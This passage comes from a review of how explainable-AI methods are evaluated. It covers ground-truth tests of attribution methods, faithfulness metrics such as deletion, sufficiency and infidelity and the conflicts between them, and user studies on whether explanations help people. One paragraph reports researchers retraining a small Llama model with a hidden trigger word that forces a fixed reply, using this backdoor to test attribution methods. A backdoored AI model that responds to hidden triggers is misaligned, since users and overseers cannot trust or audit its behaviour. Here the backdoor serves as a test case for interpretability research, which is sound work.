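- On silhouettes, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients led with only 0.38. LIME came last with 0.29, but it was the best at separating relevant pixels from random ones, at which Integrated Gradients was close to chance.
- On time series, the leader was RISE, which hides random stretches of the input and records the effect, with 0.52. Kernel SHAP scored 0.007, perhaps because it treated every time step as a separate feature.
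- On the table, the gradient scored 0.98, ahead of Integrated Gradients (0.64), Kernel SHAP (0.60) and LIME (0.56).

The gradient's near-perfect score is partly a result of how the test was designed. The test in the table "removed" a feature by lowering it by one hundredth of its range, and the effect of such a small step is almost exactly what a gradient measures. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP compared the same input with zeros, so they scored lower because they measured the effect of a different change.

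### Models that are equally accurate

Software engineers often have to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. In *metamorphic testing*, they check instead how the output should change when the input does. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied this to SHAP and LIME. They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and another 85 to predict the quality of red wine. They then kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. The table shows how often the explanations broke five rules:

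| Rule | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
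| Features with almost no attribution have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two attributions are in proportion to their features' effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both methods were much better at identifying the most influential feature than at measuring its influence. That matters to a lender who wants to tell applicants how many points each feature took off their score.

Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a rule doesn't prove an explanation is wrong. SHAP compares an input with the rest of the data, while the test shifts one feature by a fixed amount, so the two can differ on any curved model. The third rule can fail even when both explanations are perfect. For example, the models $3x_1 + 2x_2$ and $4x_1 + 5x_2$ have different top features, but the second model is more sensitive to both.

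Following the rules doesn't prove that an explanation is right either. LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 wine models on almost every input. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether the models all depend on that feature or LIME fails to show differences between them.

### From constructed models to trained ones

In XAI-Units, the success of Integrated Gradients on handcrafted networks did not fully carry over to trained ones. It made no errors on three of the four handcrafted networks in the table, but its errors on the trained versions ranged from 0.044 to 0.345. Some of this error may not come from the method, because a trained network only approximates the formula and the expected attributions may be wrong for it. When a value of zero mattered, the trained networks' own predictions had a mean squared error of 1.1, far too large for the formula to serve as ground truth.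 For the logical AND, their error was only 0.001, so this explanation is weaker there.

Failure on a handcrafted network doesn't reliably predict failure on a trained one either. When one feature cancelled another, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did better on the trained networks than on the handcrafted ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation pushes the gradients in the handcrafted network to zero, whereas training spreads the same computation over many neurons. A method's score can therefore depend on how a network computes a formula as well as on the formula itself.

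The difference was largest for a language model. Lee and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger word, then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. They made two versions, one of which gave the fixed reply more reliably but lost more of its other abilities. On that version, removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. On the other version, the methods ranked in the same order, but the best score was 0.08.

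Lee and colleagues also trained image classifiers to recognise shapes on backgrounds unrelated to the label. For a convolutional network, three gradient-based methods placed about 95% of the attribution inside the shape. For a vision transformer, a network that can relate any part of an image to any other, they placed only about 70% there. The researchers suspect that the transformer relies more on the background. If so, the methods were right to place more attribution there, and the expected answer was wrong for this network.

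## Do evaluation scores identify the better explanation?

Tests with known answers require specially built data or models. For an ordinary model, researchers score explanations with *evaluation metrics*, formulas that require only the model, the input and the explanation. Most faithfulness metrics alter the features that an explanation marks as important and measure how the model's output changes.

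### What the metrics calculate

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output in question, such as the probability of the predicted class. Let $x^{\setminus S}$ be the input without the features in the set $S$, and $x^{S}$ the input with only those features. "Without" usually means that the code replaces the features with a reference value, such as black for a pixel. If $S_i$ contains the $i$ features that the explanation ranks highest, then

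$$\text{deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} s\big(x^{\setminus S_i}\big), \qquad \text{insertion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} s\big(x^{S_i}\big).$$

Deletion removes features in order from most to least important, so a good ranking makes the score drop sharply early on and gives a low total. Insertion starts from an empty input and restores features in the same order, so a good ranking gives a high total.

Some explanations, called *rationales*, only name a set $R$ of important features. Two common metrics for them are

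$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s\big(x^{R}\big), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s\big(x^{\setminus R}\big).$$

A good rationale should have low sufficiency, because the model's score should barely change when only the rationale is kept, and high comprehensiveness, because the score should fall when the rationale is removed.

These two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives the film review "Great, never boring" a 0.9 probability of being positive. It gives 0.6 to "great" alone, 0.2 to "boring" alone, 0.85 to "never boring" and 0.6 to "great, never".

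| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| "boring" | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

"Great" scores better on sufficiency because it supports a positive verdict by itself, while "boring" scores better on comprehensiveness because removing it leaves "never" with nothing to negate. Longer rationales also get conflicting scores. "Never boring" scores better than "great, never" on sufficiency (0.05 against 0.3, where lower is better) but worse on comprehensiveness (0.3 against 0.7, where higher is better).

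Other metrics use the attributions $\phi$ themselves and not just their order. *Infidelity* changes the input by a random amount $I$ and checks whether the attributions predict the effect:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

A lower score is better. *Faithfulness correlation* removes random sets of features and calculates the correlation between the drop in the model's score and the sum of the removed features' attributions, with a higher correlation being better.

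Removal with retraining, or ROAR, deletes the top-ranked features from the training data and trains a new model on the rest. The more accuracy drops, the better the ranking scores. This avoids running a model on inputs unlike its training data, but it tests a different model from the one being explained. If a deleted feature has an exact copy among the remaining features, the new model can use the copy and be just as accurate, even if the old model relied heavily on the deleted feature.

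*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes six families of metrics, one of which is *faithfulness*. *Robustness* metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *Complexity* metrics measure how many features an explanation marks as important. The other three families test whether an explanation changes when the model is randomised, whether it highlights the right object in a picture, and whether it satisfies axioms such as completeness.

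A good score in one family of metrics is little evidence of a good score in another. A common complexity metric is the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total attribution, and lower is better. For the applicant who was refused a loan, gradient times input gave 0 to income and 8 to clean years, so its entropy is 0, the best possible. The Shapley value gave 4 to each, so its entropy is 0.69, the worst possible for two features, even though the applicant's score would be zero if either feature were missing.

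### Scores depend on how features are removed

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the reference value matters. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 image classifier and calculated deletion scores with different references, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the reference, so a researcher could pick a reference that made a favoured method look best.

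They also proved that the same thing happens with linear models. The model from the recovery test, $3x_1 + 2x_2$, returns 16 at the input (2, 5). The gradient ranks $x_1$ first there, and gradient times input ranks $x_2$ first. These are their deletion scores:

| Removing a feature means | Gradient | Gradient times input | Better (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| setting it to zero | 10 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 0 = 6 | Gradient times input |
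| lowering it by 0.5 | 14.5 + 13.5 = 28 | 15 + 13.5 = 28.5 | Gradient |

(The published theorem adds random noise between 0 and 1 and concludes that the gradient's ranking is optimal. Such noise raises the features on average, so the lowest deletion score actually goes to the reverse of the gradient's ranking. The theorem is correct for noise that lowers the features, and the optimal ranking depends on the reference either way.)

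Insertion's rankings on the ResNet-50 barely changed with the reference, but Picard and colleagues found that the reason for this stability makes insertion less trustworthy than it first looked. Insertion starts from an image that consists entirely of the reference, and about 80% of its score came from off-distribution images. The methods that scored best were therefore those that got the model past these images in the fewest steps. Deletion, by contrast, starts from the real photograph, and most of its score comes before the image goes off-distribution.

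None of the standard references removed information without producing strange images. References that erased more information also pushed images further from the training data. With many references, the model confidently predicted a class even for an image made of nothing else. A generative model can fill the gaps with realistic content, but it may put back the information that was removed. For example, if a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow.

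Picard and colleagues instead optimised an image until the activity in the network's second-to-last layer was close to zero, which gave a better compromise than the standard references. But the image differs from model to model, so scores for two models no longer come from the same test.

### Worthless explanations can score well

A reliable metric should at least give bad scores to explanations that have nothing to do with the model. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applied 14 metrics to nine real methods and three dummies: a map of random numbers, a filter that traces the edges in a picture, and a blurry spot in the centre of every image. The experiments used two networks with 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, and a third network with 2,000 small images from another collection.

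None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummies near the bottom. On the ResNet-50 networks, pixel flipping (another name for deletion) gave the random map a good rank. Another metric, which checks whether the prediction rises steadily as features are restored in order of importance, ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another. Stassin and colleagues observed that maps with scattered pixels, such as those from gradients, usually beat smoother maps on faithfulness metrics. The random map's pixels are also scattered, which may explain its good rank, because replacing pixels all over a photograph quickly makes it unlike anything in the training data.

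The rankings also depended on the reference. When the researchers ranked the methods by pixel flipping with two different references, the correlation between the two rankings was sometimes below 0.2. The correlation stayed above 0.85 for every pair of references with only one faithfulness metric, which removes whole patches of the image.

Some dummy explanations scored well without any fault in the metrics. The random map did well on randomisation metrics because it is different every time. The central spot never changes, so it is perfectly robust, and two of the three robustness metrics ranked it best. A user who chose a method by robustness alone would therefore choose the spot.

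### Do the scores repeat, and do the metrics agree?

Hedström and colleagues argue that without ground truth, nobody can check whether a metric measures the right thing, but they can still check whether it behaves consistently. Their program, MetaQuantus, makes tiny changes to the input or the network's weights that don't alter the predicted class. A metric's scores and its ranking of methods should then stay the same. It also makes large changes that flip the predicted class, after which the scores should get worse. The metric's grade, from 0 to 1, is the average of the four results.

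No metric came close to the maximum grade of 1. On ImageNet, pixel flipping got 0.70 and faithfulness correlation got 0.48. The low grades are partly due to the grading scheme. One of its four parts is the average p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the scores before and after a tiny change. If the change has no systematic effect, p-values average about 0.5, and most metrics scored around 0.5 on this part. A metric that scored 0.5 here and 1 on the other three parts would get a grade of about 0.88.

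The large changes are a questionable test for faithfulness in particular. MetaQuantus recalculates the explanation for the scrambled network, and an explanation that accurately describes that network is still faithful to it, so there is no reason for its score to drop.

The result for tiny changes is harder to dismiss. The ImageNet experiment ranked three methods, so two random orderings would agree on a third of the positions on average. With faithfulness correlation, the rankings before and after a tiny change matched in 33% to 34% of positions, no better than chance. With pixel flipping, they matched in 71% to 72%. But pixel flipping also gave a random map a good rank, so a metric can be fairly repeatable and still rank a bad explanation highly.

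Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, found much more agreement among faithfulness metrics than Stassin and colleagues, who found no pair that was significantly correlated on every model and dataset. They applied 13 methods and 17 metrics to four transformer models that classify documents, label the words on forms and receipts, or answer questions about a page. Across eight datasets, five faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and a metric related to deletion, ranked the methods similarly.

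The way features were grouped probably accounts for some of the difference. Saifullah and colleagues added up each method's attributions over whole words and image patches before scoring them, which gave scattered maps less of an advantage. All the metrics that remove features also used the same references, so their agreement is reassuring for those particular choices but does not amount to five independent confirmations.

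Saifullah and colleagues chose the references by replacing random parts of the input and keeping the reference that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every reference removes information, so any extra loss in performance probably comes from off-distribution inputs. The trade-off that Picard and colleagues found suggests that the chosen reference may instead be the one that leaves the most information in place.

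Occlusion scored highest on faithfulness and overall. The comparison favoured it because most of the faithfulness metrics also remove features, using the same references, and record the drop in the model's score. Occlusion can still suit someone who wants to know what removing a word would do, but its high scores are weak evidence that it is better for other purposes.

Two metrics did little to distinguish between explanations. Monotonicity is 1 if the model's score rises at every step as features are added back, and 0 otherwise. Any small dip makes it 0, so nearly every explanation scored 0. The version of infidelity that adds noise to the input gave almost identical values for all methods except the two based on attention. Neither metric correlated with the other metrics in the study.

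### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a metric that removes no features when it scores an explanation. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. They express each explanation as one curve $c_j$ per feature, add up the values of the curves, and compare the result with the model on data that the explanation method never saw:

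$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j), \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (f(x) - g(x))^2}{\sum (f(x) - \bar f\,)^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the model's average prediction scores 0. Fitting adjusts only the constant $\alpha_0$, so it cannot make up for a bad explanation.

Partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) both produce curves directly. ALE adds up the small changes in the prediction as a feature moves through narrow intervals, using only the data in each interval. To get curves from SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer sort people into about 20 groups by the feature's value and average the attributions in each group.

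The study tested four families of models on 13 real tabular datasets and nine artificial ones. The table shows the average results on the real data. For the middle column, a regression also rescaled each curve.

| Explanation | $R^2$ | $R^2$ with rescaled curves | $R^2$ with each curve's values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
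| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

The shuffled curves do worse than guessing the average, so the metric responds to the content of the explanation. Rescaling the curves shrinks the score gap between SHAP and partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018 (middle column), so most of the gap comes from the size of the curves and not their shape.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of partial dependence curves is the best possible reconstruction that uses one curve per feature. Consistent with this, partial dependence beat SHAP on all five artificial datasets with independent features, though only by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features are related to each other, SHAP won 12 times out of 13.

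An example shows why dependence between features can help SHAP. Suppose a model multiplies two features, $f = x_1x_2$, and each feature is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the features always have the same value, the prediction is 1, 0 or 1. Partial dependence pairs each value of $x_1$ with every value of $x_2$, and the products average zero, so both curves are flat and $R^2$ is 0. SHAP calculates attributions for the actual rows. With the marginal version, each feature gets 1/6 when both are −1 or both are 1, and −1/3 when both are 0. Added to the average prediction of 2/3, these give exactly 1 and 0, so $R^2$ is 1. If the features are independent, the SHAP attributions average zero at each feature value, so its curves are also flat, and no method with one curve per feature could do better.

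The advantage in this example comes from averaging over real rows, a step that isn't applied to partial dependence. Selbæk and Hammer checked for this by applying the same averaging directly to the model's predictions, without using an explanation method. Even with rescaling, this did worse on average than SHAP, ALE and partial dependence. Averaging alone therefore can't explain SHAP's score, but it could still account for part of SHAP's lead.

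Selbæk and Hammer conclude that which method scores better depends entirely on whether the features are dependent. Their comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the independent datasets were all artificial and the dependent ones all real, and the two groups differ in other ways. A separate experiment partly supports them. When they raised the correlation between artificial features from 0 to 0.85, rescaling began to improve the partial dependence curves, by 59% for a neural network but only 4% for a random forest. They suspect that the neural network extrapolates badly to the unrealistic feature combinations that partial dependence creates. They also left out one real dataset because partial dependence performed so badly there that the result dominated the averages.

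The metric scores only what one curve per feature can express. If an explanation correctly described how two features interact, that would not raise its score. LIME is designed to be accurate only near one input, but it is scored across the whole dataset.

The same paper also tests whether metrics can detect damaged explanations. Selbæk and Hammer added noise to the curves or shuffled their values, then counted how often each metric scored the intact explanation above the damaged one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

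| Metric | Light noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictions | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity (robustness) | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness (complexity) | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Entropy (complexity) | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

The damaged explanation usually scored better on the two complexity metrics, because noise tends to inflate one feature at random, which concentrates the credit. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, so a higher score in a table of mixed metrics does not always mean a better explanation.

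Max-sensitivity passed this test, but it is also one of the metrics that ranked the unchanging central spot best. Both kinds of damage make curves more jagged, which makes explanations less robust. If the damage had flattened the curves instead, max-sensitivity would probably have given the damaged explanations better scores.

Faithfulness correlation did best here, although it did no better than chance in MetaQuantus. Telling an intact explanation from a damaged one is easier than ranking three real methods on a single photograph. A table with a few dozen columns also has far fewer possible sets of features to sample than an image with thousands of pixels. The metric may work better on tables.

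Selbæk and Hammer explain infidelity's failure by pointing out that shuffling preserves the size of the effects, which is mostly what infidelity tests. A mismatch in units may contribute. Infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in the feature, so it treats attributions as rates, whereas SHAP values are amounts. For the linear model $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at (2, 5), with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each feature and one feature removed at a time for the correlation, the two metrics give these scores:

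| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 3 and 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value, zero reference: 6 and 10 | 2.92 | 1 |
| The same, swapped: 10 and 6 | 2.60 | −1 |
| Zero for both | 0.52 | undefined |

The Shapley values and the gradient are both exact descriptions of a model simple enough for anyone to read. But the Shapley values score worse on infidelity than the same values swapped, and worse than no attribution. On faithfulness correlation, the Shapley values get the best possible score and the gradient gets the worst.

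### Different claims or bad instruments?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that we should expect such conflicts because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of words or numbers leaves the claim unspecified. Listing the word "great" could mean that the word is enough for a positive verdict, or that the verdict depends on it. In the review, only the first claim has much support.

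To make the choices visible, Shanklin and colleagues write metrics in a common form, the *faithfulness functional*:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ to compare with the original, $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into a score. They rewrite eight metrics this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four of the eight are:

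| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large fall in the score | One comparison only |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A high remaining score | One comparison only |
| Infidelity | The input after random changes | Attributions that predict the change in the score | Average |
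| Faithfulness correlation | The input without random sets of features | Attributions that rise and fall with the drop in the score | Correlation |

They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation first for the same prediction. This can happen even with a simple model. Their example has four features that are either present or absent, and adding a feature never lowers the score. One of the three explanations exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own, and has an infidelity of zero. It comes last on the other two metrics because removing features in pairs has effects that don't show up when features are removed one at a time.

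Shanklin and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct metric, and that someone has to decide what an explanation is supposed to claim and justify that choice by how the explanation is used. They try to do this for the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants. They contrast their view with a harsher one in earlier research, which found some faithfulness metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

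Their argument works well for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both calculations for the film review are exact, so better measurement would not bring their results closer together. The argument also fits the linear model, where infidelity tests a claim about rates and faithfulness correlation tests one about amounts.

It works less well for some of the failures in the experiments. No sensible reading of "faithful" makes a random map better than most real methods, and a metric that gives almost every explanation a zero cannot support any claim. The functional can't reveal such faults because it reproduces each metric exactly. Its formal conditions are also easy to meet. A metric that rewarded rationales whose removal *raises* the score would satisfy all of them, although it would favour features that count against the prediction.

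Shanklin and colleagues allow that a setting such as the reference can be a legitimate choice in one case and a source of error in another. If a loan applicant wants to know how they compare with a typical successful applicant, the reference is part of the question, and a different reference should give a different ranking. A researcher who paints pixels black or grey only wants a stand-in for "missing", so if the ranking of methods changes with the colour, the change is measurement error.

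## Do explanations that score well help people?

Faithfulness metrics are calculated without testing explanations on people, so an explanation could score well on even a flawless metric and still be one that nobody can use. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to watch people use them.

One measure is *simulatability*, how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. In a forward test, people study explained cases and then predict the output for unfamiliar ones. In a counterfactual test, they see one explained case and predict what the model would do if that case changed. For example, a person might see the refused loan applicant's Shapley values and predict the score if the applicant got a raise.

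Researchers also test whether people notice a model's errors or biases, and whether they make better decisions with the model's help. A test of decisions needs three groups. One works alone, one sees only the model's prediction, and one sees the prediction with an explanation. Only the difference between the last two groups is due to the explanation.

### Early tests of simulatability

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first simulation tests designed to isolate the effect of explanations. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of classifier, one that classified film reviews and one that used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

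The students predicted the same outputs before and after seeing explanations, so any improvement came from the explanations. The model was wrong in half the cases, so guessing the true answer didn't help. In the forward test, the explained cases differed from the tested ones, because a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability and would have revealed the answer.

Only two of the five methods clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20), from an average of about 71%. A prototype method, which compares each input with a similar known case, raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by about 10 points (1 to 18). But the prototype method is a separate network that explains its own predictions, so its result doesn't show that anyone understood the original classifier better.

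Even these results are tentative. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, by type of data and by type of test, and chance alone would make about one of them significant at the 5% level. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the other methods could have real benefits the study didn't detect.

The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind the output, but these ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. A combination of four methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

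### Heatmaps on three image tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six attribution methods on 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant went through three rounds. In a round they studied five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, a heatmap for each image. They then predicted the network's output for seven new images without heatmaps. If $K$ is the number of images studied so far, the usefulness of a method is

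$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy after studying } K \text{ images with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after studying the same images without them}},$$

and the overall score combines the three rounds. A score above 1 means that the heatmaps helped.

The first task used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used a network that sorted leaves into two plant families that a layperson could not distinguish by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, two classes that a standard ResNet-50 often confuses. Asterisks mark scores significantly better than the score with no explanation.

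| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People predicted the husky network's output correctly 62% of the time on average without heatmaps and 82% with Grad-CAM. No method helped on the fox task. SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant benefit on two tasks. The gradient was one of the least useful methods for huskies but tied for first for leaves, so the ranking from one task did not carry over to the other.

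The last row comes from a control group that saw maps marking eye-catching parts of each image, made without using the network. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, though the score of 1.02 on the leaves doesn't fit that conclusion.

They then compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured by deletion. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. This result is good evidence against choosing a method by its deletion score, though it rests on only 12 data points (six methods on two tasks). It is weaker evidence about faithfulness itself, because Picard and colleagues showed that deletion rankings change with the reference input.

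The complexity of the heatmaps, measured by how well they compress as image files, did not explain why no method worked on the fox task. The visual similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes was a better predictor. If a heatmap marks the ears of both kinds of fox, it shows where the network found its evidence but not whether the network responded to the ears' shape, size or colour. This explanation is plausible, but the three tasks also differed in their networks and in how often the predictions were wrong. Fel's later thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), took up the idea and turned to concept-based methods, which try to identify what the network detects at the marked location.

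### Metrics and users on the same film reviews

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, argue that theoretical guarantees can fail in a particular domain, so methods need to be tested on real data. They used 50,000 film reviews and a classifier that was 86% accurate. SHAP, for example, had a faithfulness correlation of −0.10 when the classifier used 100 different words and 0.78 when it used 1,000. With 10,000 words, SHAP needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory.

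Forty-two people then judged four methods: two surrogates, which are simple models that imitate the classifier as a whole; anchors, which give rules for part of the data; and LIME, which explains single reviews. The first column uses a different metric for each type of explanation, so only the two surrogates are directly comparable there.

| Method | Automatic score, 10,000 words | Time to classify a review | Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | Most trusted by |
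|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression surrogate | 0.99 (agreement with the classifier) | mostly longer | 3.04 | 27 people |
| Decision tree surrogate | 0.76 (agreement with the classifier) | shorter | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | 0.65 (cases the rule gets right) | shorter | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.92 (faithfulness correlation) | mixed | 2.55 | 2 |

Cesarini and colleagues call Anchors, a rule-based method, the most useful because it shortened response times the most, yet only one of 39 people trusted it more than the other methods. Feature-based explanations scored better on the metrics, but rule-based ones saved more time.

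However, response time is a questionable measure of usefulness. Participants had to judge whether a review was positive, not predict the classifier's output, and the tree's rules ended with an instruction on which answer to choose. They could follow these rules quickly without understanding anything about the classifier. Cesarini and colleagues don't report whether the faster answers were correct.

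### Do explanations improve decisions?

The largest recent synthesis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), is a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people chose between two answers. It measures effects in standard deviations of accuracy.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
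| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 puts the average person with help ahead of about 70% of those without it. An effect of 0.09 puts the average person with an explanation ahead of about 54% of those who saw only the prediction. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction.

The small effect may also be an overestimate. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not significant in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between these types could be due to chance.

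Haag left out studies in which people predict the model's output, so the meta-analysis doesn't contradict the husky result. A person can learn how a model works without making better decisions, especially if the model's advice is already good.

Some recent studies found clear benefits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two controlled experiments and finds that all three types of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive text. In a study in *Transferable XAI* (2026), people estimated a system's output more accurately if they had received explanations. Explanations that linked a new task to a familiar one also helped them remember which factors mattered.

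### How many papers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and counted in stages:

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Title or abstract mentions explainable AI or a similar term | 18,254 |
| Title or abstract also mentions a test with people | 253 |
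| Paper is on topic | 237 |
| Paper reports a test with people | 128 |

The final count is 0.7% of the first, but it comes from reading only the 253 papers that passed the second stage. The search for those papers was narrow. It required a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" is not on the list, so an abstract that mentions only a "user study" would not qualify. The paper on the heatmap experiment with 1,150 people would not even count as an explainability paper, because its title and abstract never place a word like "explainable" next to "AI" or "machine learning".

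The true share is therefore probably well above 1%. A review by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences included an evaluation with users. A share that high would mean that Suh and colleagues' estimate is too low by a factor of nearly thirty, whereas they argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) found 100 articles with relevant user studies in one part of the field.

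The broader complaint still holds, since most papers in either count did not test with users. Some of the tests were also poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants thought the explanation was explainable.

### Why faithful explanations fail and unfaithful ones please

A faithful explanation may answer a question the user didn't ask. Hase and Bansal give the example of a positive review that called a film "bittersweet". An anchor correctly identified this word as enough to make a positive verdict likely. The students then had to predict the verdict on an altered review in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and a few other words changed. The anchor didn't help them predict that the verdict would become negative, because it applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet". Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing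 the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that most interfaces build in such mismatches by making people choose a technique before they know which questions it can answer. They propose having a language model choose the technique, but have not tested whether this helps.

Too much detail can also make an explanation useless. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all the network's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but that nobody could use it to predict an output. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations slowed responses and lowered satisfaction.

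Some people misread an explanation by applying it too broadly, for instance by assuming that the refused applicant's gradient of 0 for income holds for all applicants. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses a conversational guide to correct such misreadings.

Overreliance is a problem even when people read an explanation correctly, because a faithful explanation shows which features the model used but not whether it was right to use them. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases. A person who overrules 10 of its 20 errors and 5 of its correct answers gets 85 right. If faithful explanations lead that person to accept every prediction, the person gets only 80 right.

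People can like unfaithful explanations because they judge explanations by whether they make sense. In the study by Cesarini and colleagues, people justified their judgements by saying, for example, that the words were "really related to the movie". Words related to the movie would be just as convincing if the classifier ignored them.

An explanation that contains nothing about how the model works is less likely to score well on a simulation test than on ratings, but it still can. *ALMANACS* (2023), a simulatability benchmark for language models, describes the risk that an explanation simply helps the reader find the right answer. If the model is usually right, the reader will then predict it well. Including as many wrong predictions as right ones, as Hase and Bansal did, reduces this risk. Colin and colleagues did the same for huskies and foxes. For leaves, they relied on participants not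 knowing any botany.

### What else a user study measures

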